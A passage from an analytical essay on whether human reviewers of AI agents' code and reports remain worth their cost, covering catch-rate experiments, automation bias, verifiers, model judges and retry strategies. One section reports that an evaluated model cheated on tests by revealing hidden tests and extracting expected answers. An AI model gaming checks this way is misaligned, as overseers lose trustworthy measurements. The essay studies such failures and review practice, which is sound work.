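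These reviewers were reading unfamiliar code. A maintainer who knows the project might do better, or might do worse at the end of a long day with a colleague waiting for approval. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites a study in which 54% to 56% of code reviews missed at least one bug, though this doesn't give the share of bugs missed.

Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of bugs in longer changes. In the Java experiment, 61% of participants found the discount bug when its file came first and 36% when it came last. The difference was smaller for the shipping bug, 52% against 43%, and could be due to chance. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Most thought a bug's position had not affected whether they found it.

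In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, too, the estimated odds of finding a problem were lowest in the two longest programs. In one of these, a text-handling library of more than 400 lines, the odds were about an eighth of those in a short maze generator. But the programs differed in more than length, and the result for the other long program was not statistically significant.

Doctors did no better than developers in an experiment by Biro and colleagues, described in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). The doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They missed omissions about as often as false statements. At that catch rate, the review range in the worked example is very narrow or empty.

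None of these experiments compares how many faults people find in AI-written and human-written code. The label experiment suggests that reviewers give AI code more time. But agents may make different mistakes from people, in code that looks more polished, and experiments with planted bugs don't test for that.

### A company that doubled its output

Reviewers in experiments have nothing else to do. At work, the time available for each check depends on how much there is to check, and agents can quickly increase that amount.

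*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The data cover 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the product. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

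By April 2026, active developers were writing 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025. The company's own measure, which counts only merged pull requests but includes engineers who produced none that month, rose 2.31-fold.

It is less certain how much of this AI caused. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that, at April 2026 usage levels, AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

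| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests written per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers did about as much careful review as before, and the extra code went through with a bare approval or no human review.

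He et al. found no sign that quality had collapsed. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to follow with a bug fix than with a new feature. The merge rate fell gradually, but AI-written pull requests were merged as often as others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

This result has several possible explanations. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. The company may have skipped human review mainly on safe changes, where skipping it would also be right under the break-even rule. Human reviewers may never have caught many of the faults that lead to a change being reversed, which would fit the experiments. There may also be harm that these measures miss, such as code slowly becoming harder to maintain. The data don't show which of these explanations are correct,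 but they are evidence against a sudden fall in quality.

After adjusting for size, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. This suggests that review had become the bottleneck, but the interval includes waiting, so it doesn't show that reviewers spent 20% longer working on them.

### Automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's output because it is usually right, even when they could have spotted the error. Psychologists call this automation bias. It differs from ordinary carelessness because the machine's answer changes what the person concludes.

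*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made twelve of the other forty wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
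|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. The supposed AI was right on 38 of the 50 mammograms (76%), so people can defer to an agent that isn't especially reliable. That success rate falls within the band where review is supposed to be most useful.

The effect isn't always so large. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians rejected about three-quarters of the wrong diagnoses. These errors may have been easier to catch because a clinician can look for the irregular rhythm in the trace, whereas a mammogram rating depends more on judgement. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder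 to verify, and that explanations from the AI do not reliably help. Sometimes they increase trust in a wrong answer.

Similarly, developers who start from an AI's list of problems tend to focus on that list. In another part of their experiment, Tufano and colleagues gave reviewers a GPT-4 review that already contained 42% of the planted problems on average. The reviewers finished with a median of 50%, the same as without help. Adding half of the missing problems would have brought them to about 71%. They kept most of what GPT-4 had flagged and found little else because they concentrated on those lines.

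People who use AI throughout a task also sometimes work faster but less accurately. *Counting the Bandages* cites an experiment in which consultants received a task chosen to be just beyond the model's abilities. Those given the model finished sooner but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted it too much or seen little reason to check carefully in an experiment, and the published data can't separate these explanations.

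### Rare faults are easier to miss

As agents improve and faults become rarer, a reviewer could miss a larger share of them even without automation bias. This is the low-prevalence effect: people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, whether a person or a machine produced the material. People who seldom find anything probably stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a fault.

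*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that when annotators sorted items into targets and non-targets, they missed a larger share of the targets and raised fewer false alarms as targets became rarer. In one experiment, they missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the items were targets.

A reviewer faces the same 10% rate of faults when an agent succeeds nine times in ten. Quick labelling decisions are very different from reading code for an hour, so the miss rate may not apply to code review. But the direction of the effect is a problem for the break-even rule, which assumes that reviewers catch a fixed share of faults.

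Suppose an agent gets 80% of jobs right and a reviewer catches 80% of the faults. Four faults per hundred jobs get through. If the agent improves to 90% but the reviewer, who now sees half as many faults, catches only 50% of them, five get through, so the final work is slightly worse. Review is also no longer worth its cost at this success rate, although it would be if the reviewer still caught 80%.

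More reviewers won't necessarily help. A majority vote usually beats a single reviewer when each person misses fewer than half of the faults, but does worse when each misses more than half. If three people each have a 55% chance of missing a fault, independently, the majority misses it 57% of the time. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* found that, in practice, pooling more judgements did not lower the miss rate in the condition where individuals missed more than half. Sending work back if any reviewer objects would avoid this problem but cause more false alarms.

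### Why a rational reviewer also catches less

Neither bias is needed for the share of faults caught to fall. The model of checking in *Counting the Bandages* assumes a reviewer who knows exactly how often the agent errs and wants to keep the total cost low. The longer she looks, the likelier she is to find a fault if there is one, but each extra minute helps less than the last. In symbols, she finds an existing fault within V minutes with probability

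1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find a fault. If q is the agent's error rate, R the time to repair a fault and c the time lost if it gets through, the best checking time is

V = κ × ln(q/q₀), where q₀ = κ/(c − R)

If the agent's error rate is below q₀, the reviewer does best not to check at all. If it is above q₀, she does best to check just long enough that faults get through in a share q₀ of all jobs. That share is the same however high the agent's error rate is, so while the rate stays above q₀, a better agent saves her time but doesn't improve the finished work.

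In the paper's example, finding a fault takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses 600 minutes. This makes q₀ about 0.85%. The last column of the table is for a reviewer who believes faults are a tenth as common as they really are.

| Agent's error rate | Best checking time | Faults caught | Faults caught by an over-trusting reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 min | 96% | 58% |
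| 5% | 9 min | 83% | none |
| 1% | 1 min | 15% | none |

A low catch rate is therefore not always a failure. At an error rate of 1%, the rational reviewer misses most faults because looking for them would cost more than the faults do. Over-trust does cause losses, but it is hard to notice because the reviewer appears more productive. An AI reviewer showed the same pattern in the paper's experiment. When the prompt understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of reports, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate.

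A firm would need to check about 352 drafts of the same kind, without finding a single fault, to be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below 0.85%. The formulas depend on the assumed pattern of search. With other patterns, the share of jobs with missed faults varies as the agent changes, but over-trust still never makes the reviewer slower or the work better.

### Making checks cheaper

Reducing κ, the time it takes to find a fault, helps most in this model. At an error rate of 5%, cutting κ from 5 minutes to 1 shortens the optimal checking time from 9 minutes to about 3.5 and raises the share of faults caught from 83% to 97%. A more accurate agent would also save time, but it would not reduce the number of faults that get through until it was accurate enough to leave unchecked.

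Some work has a low κ by nature, such as finding a bug that takes a day to track down and two minutes to confirm. For other work, the agent can make review easier by supplying what the reviewer needs. If a report links every figure to the page and line it came from, she can check each one without searching the source. She would still have to look for omissions separately, because a missing figure has no link. *Counting the Bandages* predicts that sources, tests and clear displays of changes would reduce both faults and total time, but its experiment did not test this on people.

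Tests written before the agent starts can save a reviewer from reading much of the code. In METR's study of 18 software issues, a reviewer with the original programmers' tests could have rejected 62% of the agent's attempts without reading them. The reviewer would still have had to read the rest carefully, because passing the tests did not make the code ready to merge.

The benefits of splitting a change into smaller parts are less clear than programmers often assume. In an experiment with 28 developers, *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) found that splitting a change into coherent parts reduced the number of wrongly reported problems, but did not increase the number of real defects found or improve the developers' understanding of the change. Smaller changes may still help by keeping risky code away from the end of a long review, where it gets less attention. Putting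 the riskiest file first would achieve some of this without splitting the change.

How much AI helps reviewers depends on when they see its output. Tufano and colleagues also gave some reviewers a list of every planted problem and told them that an AI had written it. The reviewers kept nearly every item but saved no time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The researchers suggest showing reviewers an automated review only after they finish their own, so that it adds to their search without narrowing it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review did not find it easier to keep up with the volume.

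The developers in that survey rated other measures as more useful, such as organizations giving review more time and support, and authors checking their own AI-written code before passing it on. The survey collected opinions and did not measure defects. Still, having authors check first could save time, because an author already knows what she asked the agent for, while a reviewer has to work it out. Keeping the prompt with the code may also help reviewers, since 14 of the 32 participants in the eye-tracking experiment used the prompt in the label to guide their review.

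Review may also be worth more than the planted-bug experiments suggest. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% of developers said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 56% said they now put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem. A reviewer who stops a team from building the wrong feature saves far more than one who finds a missing line, but no experiment here measures how often that happens. Attention also seems to matter in real projects. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* cites research in which files that later proved defective had been checked faster and by fewer reviewers. The link may not be causal, because busy teams may both review quickly and write worse code.

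A firm can measure its own reviewers by planting known faults in their work queue and removing any they miss before the work takes effect. If they find 25 out of 50, the true share of faults they catch is probably between 36% and 64%, which is enough to rule out the 80% in the worked example. Planting faults would also make faults more common, which might counter some of the low-prevalence effect. But reviewers would spend time on faults that no agent had made, and the measured share would be too high if the planted faults were easier to spot than real ones.

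## Can automated checks and repeated attempts replace the reviewer?

A free automated check can save as much money as a human reviewer while catching far fewer faults. The reviewer in the experiments finds half the faults and costs 27, where the work itself costs 100. At an 80% success rate and a loss of 500 per missed fault, a free check would match her savings by catching only 14% of the faults, provided it rejected no more good work than she does. But a firm can use both, so the check makes her unnecessary only if the work that passes it is good enough to use without her review.

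An automated check on an agent's work is called a verifier. Some verifiers run the work, as a test suite does with code. Others, such as a second language model acting as a judge, only read it. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) compares the two approaches. Running code shows what it does, but each task may need its own environment, and the tests can be brittle. A model that only reads the code needs fewer resources but is less reliable, and its verdict can depend on the solution's style.

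### How often accepted work is right

Let p be the agent's success rate, s the share of good work that the verifier accepts, and g the share of bad work that it accepts. Out of all attempts, a share p·s is good and accepted, and a share (1 − p)·g is bad and accepted. The share of accepted work that is right is therefore

p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·g)

Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and a verifier accepts 95% of good work and 20% of bad work. Out of 100 attempts, the verifier accepts an average of 47.5 good results and 10 bad ones, so 83% of the accepted work is right. If it accepts only 2% of bad work, that share rises to 98%.

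In the worked example, a reviewer who catches 80% of faults is worth paying as long as less than about 91% of the work she sees is correct. At a 50% success rate, she would still be worth paying after the verifier that accepts 20% of bad work, but not after the one that accepts 2%. A verifier that accepts the same share of good work would make her unnecessary if it accepted less than about 9% of bad work. At an 80% success rate, about 36% would be low enough, because there is less bad work to begin with. These thresholds assume that she catches faults the verifier missed as often as any others. If those faults are harder for her to see, her review is worth less.

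### What repeated attempts add

A verifier can also choose among attempts. In best-of-n, the agent makes n attempts and the verifier keeps the one it scores highest. In a common variant, the agent retries until the verifier accepts an attempt. Best-of-n delivers a result even if all n attempts are bad, unless the verifier also applies a minimum score. If retrying ends without an accepted attempt, a person has to do the job.

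Whether retrying helps depends on why the agent fails. The erratic and consistent agents from earlier both succeed half the time, but the erratic agent succeeds at random and the consistent agent always succeeds on the same tasks. The table shows how much of each agent's accepted work is right, using a verifier that accepts 95% of good work.

| Agent | Bad work accepted | Right after 1 attempt | Up to 3 attempts | Up to 10 attempts |
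|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 20% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Consistent | 20% | 83% | 67% | 53% |
| Consistent | 2% | 98% | 94% | 85% |

Ten attempts raise the erratic agent's share of jobs with an accepted result from 58% to almost 100%, and the accepted results are as good as before. The consistent agent gains almost nothing, because the verifier accepts most of its good work the first time. On jobs the consistent agent can't do, the verifier has ten chances to accept a bad result, and it eventually does so on 89% of them.

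GPT-5 always solved a third of METR's two-hour tasks and never solved another third, so its record falls between the two. If it succeeds half the time on the remaining third, allowing ten attempts would lower the share of accepted work that is correct from 83% to 63%.

These calculations assume that, for a task of known difficulty, the attempts are independent and so are the verifier's verdicts on them. The assumption about verdicts is doubtful, because a test that misses a mistake once will miss it every time the agent repeats it. If the verdict depended only on the task, the consistent agent's figure would stay at 83% however often it tried.

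If the verdicts are independent, a firm can do better by counting how many attempts the verifier accepts. The verifier would accept about two in ten attempts at a job the agent can't do, and nine or ten in ten at a job it can. If the firm used a result only when the verifier accepted at least six of ten attempts, about 99% of the consistent agent's accepted work would be right. So the fall to 53% comes from stopping at the first acceptance. But counting takes ten attempts for every job, and it can't catch a mistake that the verifier misses every time.

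### The early experiments

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repeated attempts help on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts. The best published result for a single attempt was then 43%. Five attempts by DeepSeek's model solved more issues than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the price.

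The same tests picked the winning attempt and scored it, so the 56% was calculated as if the tests were never wrong. Where no tests existed, most of the benefit disappeared. On a set of maths problems, a small Llama model found the right answer at least once for 83% of the problems in 100 attempts, and for 98% in 10,000. But someone who didn't know the answers would have to choose one of the attempts. To make that choice, Brown and colleagues tried majority votes and a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and their best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

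In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) accepted solutions that passed the ordinary tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and then checked those solutions with a much larger set of tests. Accepted solutions from weaker models were wrong more often. Some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries.

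Stroebl and colleagues also included a penalty for accepting a wrong solution. When the penalty was four times the value of a right solution, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even though attempts were free. Most exercises were either easy or hard for a given model. The easy ones passed within a few attempts, so later attempts went to the hard ones, where a solution that passed the tests was more likely to be wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, they estimated that the tests accepted a quarter of wrong solutions. Their estimates imply that 84% of accepted solutions are right with one attempt and 72% with unlimited attempts.

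### How accurate are model judges?

Most work has no test suite, so the obvious substitute for a human reviewer is another model. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured how often model judges accept bad code. The models judged whether patches written by 35 versions of a coding agent solved 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified, without running the patches. Li compared their verdicts with the results of the projects' tests. The table gives the median across the 35 versions. The last column applies the formula to an agent that succeeds half the time.

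| Judge | Bad patches accepted | Good patches rejected | Accepted patches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 10% | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66% | 13% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40% | 22% | 66% |

Even the strictest of these judges is far from the 9% that would make the reviewer in the worked example unnecessary. This may be partly because the tests sometimes fail correct code. Li gave another model the maintainers' own fix and had it recheck a sample of the failed patches that at least two judges had accepted. It disagreed with the tests on 23% of them. Correcting for this lowered the judges' average false-acceptance rates by only two to four percentage points, though no human engineers checked the patches.

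On the same issues, the judges' false-acceptance rate was also 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the more capable half of the agents than for the other half. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding about weak models, because a strong agent produces fewer bad patches, but each one is more likely to look right. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time can tolerate a laxer verifier, but the verifier may also miss a larger share of its bad patches, which offsets some of the benefit of a better agent.

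A firm can't fix this by measuring its judge's error rates once and correcting for them. When Li used a judge's error rates on one version of an agent to correct the judge's verdicts on the next, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

A stricter judge isn't necessarily better, because it may also reject good work. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, GPT-6 Sol accepted only 7% of failed conversations, compared with 57% for GPT-5 mini, but it also rejected 79% of successful ones. Retrying can make up for those rejections when attempts are cheap and private, but a company can't repeat a conversation with a customer five times.

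Model judges do better when they have a correct answer to compare against. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) used a model to judge repairs to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model's verdicts agreed with about 90% of earlier manual comparisons between agents' repairs and the developers' own. This is useful for benchmarks, but a firm that needs an agent to write a repair has no correct one to compare it against.

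### AI code reviewers

Unlike a judge, a code reviewer has to say what is wrong. *SWE-PRBench* (March 2026) found that none of eight models detected more than 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. However, human comments are a questionable standard because they include matters of taste and leave out bugs the reviewers missed.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, used confirmed bugs instead. They collected 1,000 changes to 98 open-source projects. Each change had introduced a bug that people later fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged, and the other half were found afterwards. The AI reviewers weren't told that the changes contained bugs.

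The best of them, based on Claude Opus 5, found 72% of the bugs within its first five comments. It found 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64% of those they had missed. Reviewing each change cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 48% of the bugs.

The human reviewers scored 50% on this benchmark because Yang and colleagues chose equal numbers of bugs that the reviewers had caught and missed, so the AI's higher score doesn't show that it is the better reviewer. Together, the AI and the original reviewers would have caught 82% of these bugs, so removing the human reviewers would have raised the share missed from 18% to 28%.

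The AI reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two large private repositories at one company. In the open-source projects, 46% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 23% in the private ones. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaved when it ran. AI reviewers also missed more bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of file. They were better than people at catching severe bugs and worse at spotting code that would be hard to maintain.

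Every change in the benchmark had a bug, so it couldn't measure how often a reviewer rejects good changes. These results therefore don't show whether an AI reviewer could decide alone what goes into a product. Opus 5 made about six comments per change. Some of the comments that don't match a recorded bug may still describe real bugs, but a firm that blocked every change with a comment would block nearly every change.

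*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, concludes that AI is better at finding bugs than at establishing which of them are real. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, reported that his project had fixed more than a hundred problems found by AI tools, but he still thought a person had to filter and assess the tools' reports. AI review of this kind can raise the share of faults that a human reviewer catches, but she still has to check which reports are real.

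### Errors that models share

A firm could use several verifiers and accept only work that passes them all. If two verifiers each accept 95% of good work and 20% of bad work, and their errors are independent, together they accept 4% of bad work. For an agent that succeeds half the time, 96% of the accepted work would be right. But if the second verifier accepts 80% of the bad work that got past the first, that share is only 85%, compared with 83% for a single verifier.

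Evidence suggests that models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions both got wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Improving the verifier and the agent together could therefore make their errors more similar. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found shared errors between two quite different kinds of judge. Language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialized scoring model, even with more reasoning effort.

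AI and human reviewers also seem to look for different things. *PROBE* (2026) asked agents to search whole codebases for bugs, and they found at most 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. A panel of model judges rated most of the agents' other findings as real bugs, though the judges may share the agents' errors. The agents tended to find local faults, such as wrong arithmetic, while the maintainers more often fixed incomplete handling of inputs or errors in the parts of a program that other software uses. These differences are a reason to keep both kinds of reviewer, at least where missed faults could have serious consequences.

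Tests share fewer errors with the agent because they run the code, but only if the agent didn't write them. An agent that misunderstands the file conversion will write tests that confirm its misunderstanding. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) addresses this by having separate models write tests from a specification that a person has approved. Only 0.7% to 2.3% of these tests rejected correct work, mostly because they required behaviour that the specification had left open. The software that ran the tests caused more trouble. It silently failed a whole category of them, and the fault was discovered only when the agent that had written the code rejected the results.

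### Requirements that no test covers

A test checks only the requirements someone thought to include. In the kernel experiment, an agent could pass by stopping a crash. Some agents did this by replacing a faulty value with a valid one instead of making the program report an error, as it should have.

*RoboDx* (2026), a benchmark of faults in robot software, shows that even a very careful verifier can accept bad work. In a trial with known answers, the verifier checked a correct repair for each of 296 tasks twice, accepting it both times, and rejected all 1,480 wrong repairs. Those wrong repairs came from five simple recipes, such as deleting tests, and all left the original fault in place. But the verifier accepted two repairs from real agents that broke a written requirement by telling the robot to turn after its mission had finished. A verifier's record against artificial errors therefore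 underestimates how much real bad work it will accept.

Gaps like this can be closed one at a time. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes using models to find inputs that expose wrong patches among those that passed, and turning each input into a new test. This added 493 tests to 143 tasks. Two people checked 15 of the patches that the models had judged wrong. One agreed that 10 were wrong, and the other agreed on 12. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) reports similar success in finding inputs that expose wrong programs in programming contests.

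Tests that are too strict are a more common problem. An audit in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found 28 defects in its verifiers; 24 rejected good work and only 2 accepted bad work. Those 2 may matter more, because accepting bad work limits how reliable the results can ever be, while rejecting good work leads to extra attempts.

Much of this repair still needs people. For *CWE-bench* (2026), which tests agents on security fixes, researchers read the cases where model judges and the automated checks disagreed. Sometimes they corrected the check, and sometimes they corrected the judges' instructions. A firm that replaces its reviewers with verifiers will still need some of those reviewers to repair the verifiers. This work takes much less time per job if one verifier serves thousands of jobs, but the firm saves no time if each job needs its own verifier.

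### When the agent exploits the check

An agent can also deliberately satisfy a verifier without doing the task. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

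The model's 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Successes | over 270 h | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so a few scoring decisions can change the estimate a lot. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, while 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

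A firm that relied on the scoring code alone would have trusted this model with jobs more than twenty times as long as it would have under METR's usual rule. Excluding the cheating requires examining how the agent got its result, and METR uses people for part of that. The problem is worst on long tasks, because they offer more opportunities for a shortcut and give the reviewer more to read. Retrying until the tests pass makes it worse, because the agent gets more chances to find a way around them.

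METR believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks influence how often a model cheats, so clearer rules could help. A firm could also keep the tests where the agent can't reach them. But training may make cheating more common. Stroebl and colleagues warned in 2024 that models trained against imperfect verifiers might learn to exploit the verifiers' weaknesses.

### Which tasks lose their reviewer first

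The case for replacing the reviewer is strongest in formal mathematics. A proof checker is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Apart from bugs in the checker, it accepts no invalid proofs, so g is practically zero and retrying is safe. With enough attempts, the Llama models that Brown and colleagues tested solved more of 130 competition problems in Lean than GPT-4o did in a single attempt. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

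Recurring jobs with a fixed specification, such as the nightly file conversion, probably come next. The company can compare the output with known examples, add a test whenever a fault gets through, and spread the cost of the verifier over years of use. Small code changes in well-tested projects are close behind, especially when any bug would be visible in the changed lines and the company can easily undo a mistake.

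Reviewers will stay longest where quality depends on things nobody has written down, such as whether a change suits the rest of a product or whether a report leaves out something its reader needs. A better verifier doesn't help much with these, because someone would first have to specify what to check.

Task length has little to do with the order in which tasks stop needing a reviewer. A proof that would take a mathematician a month could stop needing one before a five-minute message to a patient does. Among tasks whose length falls between an agent's 80% and 50% horizons, those with strong checks may already need no reviewer, while similar tasks without them still do.

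A firm can test whether its own verifier is ready by giving it results known to be bad. If the verifier rejects about 32 in a row, the firm can be 95% confident that it accepts less than 9% of bad work. The bad results should be real failures by the agent now in use, because artificial faults are too easy to catch and an older agent's failures may be less convincing.

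## Where do firms keep human reviewers, and where have they dropped them?

Programmers are dropping approval of an agent's individual actions much faster than they are dropping review of its finished work. We would expect this from the cost comparison, because an agent may ask for permission dozens of times before it produces anything a person can judge. There is less evidence from other fields. Usage data rarely include the agent's success rate on the jobs people review, so they can't show directly whether those jobs lie between its 80% and 50% horizons.

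### How often do people let agents act without asking?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and businesses that build their own agents on its models through its API. At the time, Claude Code asked permission for each action by default, but users could let it approve everything automatically. Anthropic's later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds figures on how people answer these requests. The Pragmatic Engineer newsletter's *Interesting AI coding stats from Cursor* gives a comparable figure for Cursor, a rival coding tool.

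| Product | What the measure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sessions with everything approved automatically | about 20% for new users, over 40% after 750 sessions |
| Claude Code | Turns (single stretches of work) that the user interrupts | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
| Claude Code | Permission requests that users reject | 3% |
| Claude Code | Proposed plans that users reject | 39% |
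| Claude Code | Sessions that start with permission requests switched off | 25% |
| Anthropic's API | Actions that appear to have a person in the loop | 73% |
| Cursor | AI changes committed without a manual step | about 10%, rising to about 40% within a month |

None of these figures includes reviews of finished work. Someone may let the agent run every command and still read the whole change before it goes into the product, or approve each command and never read the result. Anthropic also can't see any reviews its business customers do later. The Cursor figure is also ambiguous, because it is a share of changes in the newsletter's heading but a share of developers in the text.

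Experienced users use automatic approval more and also interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Approving every step becomes impractical for people who run several agents at once. According to Cursor, 87% of its most engaged users started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25% of moderately engaged users.

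The difference between plans and permission requests fits the break-even rule. Suppose a plan takes two minutes to read and rejecting a bad one saves ten minutes of wasted work (invented numbers). With 39% of plans rejected, each two-minute reading saves almost four minutes of work on average. A permission request concerns one small action, and users reject only 3% of them. The requests can still be worthwhile, since preventing one deletion could justify thousands of clicks, but the low rejection rate suggests that many people approve them by reflex.

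A person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest API tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex. This conflicts with the hypothesis that review belongs only in the band. If people reviewed only what agents do unreliably, the simplest tasks should have had the least involvement. However, the percentages are based on counts of actions, and complex tasks contain too many for a person to approve each one. Experienced users may also account for more of the complex tasks. The figures are also estimates, because Claude did the classification.

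### Do people still read the finished code?

Some companies no longer require people to approve each action an agent takes, but still have them review the finished work. A team at Adobe uses agents to build and check the pages that show prices and promotions in more than 90 countries, and its engineers then review the finished pull requests. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, agents run experiments overnight and return finished pull requests for review in the morning. Both examples come from Anthropic, which sells the product, but they show that companies can give agents more autonomy during a task and still have people review the result.

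Public data on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, give very different rates of review:

- *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects. Its counts imply that only 16% had a recorded human review.
- Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human-written ones.
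- Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found no human reviewer on 44% of 230 merged pull requests from May and June 2026.

The samples partly explain the disagreement. The 16% figure comes from a sample that includes unmerged pull requests, many of which a maintainer may have closed or ignored without comment. Amplifying's sample is small, and its review rates range from 33% for Claude Code to 88% for Cursor. Maintainers can also read code without leaving a record.

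Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's code reverses depending on who counts as a reviewer. In the data from Agarwal and colleagues, 40% of agent pull requests were examined only by the developer who had asked the agent for the change. A company that wants an independent second opinion would call those requests unreviewed. For measuring cost, they still count as human-reviewed, because a person spent time on them.

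The fall from over 50% to 14% is the clearest sign that people have restored review after dropping it, and it happened while agents were improving. Agarwal and colleagues describe how people were willing to merge agents' output unchecked at first, but later followed ordinary practice. They also cite research showing that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both could be true if more changes now get a reviewer but each reviewer reads less carefully, much as He and colleagues found at one company.

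*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), projects merged 68% of pull requests that only people had reviewed and 45% of those that only AI tools had reviewed. The AI comments were often of little use, but the difference doesn't prove that human review caused more pull requests to be merged. Maintainers may not have bothered to review changes they didn't want.

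In June 2026, developers merged between 59% and 67% of pull requests from Cursor's cloud agents, depending on how long the developer had talked to the agent. Merging is only a rough measure of success, because developers also abandon good changes and merge faulty ones. By that measure, the agents' success rate is between 50% and 80%, the range where the worked example with a good reviewer favours review.

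### Teams that ship code nobody has read

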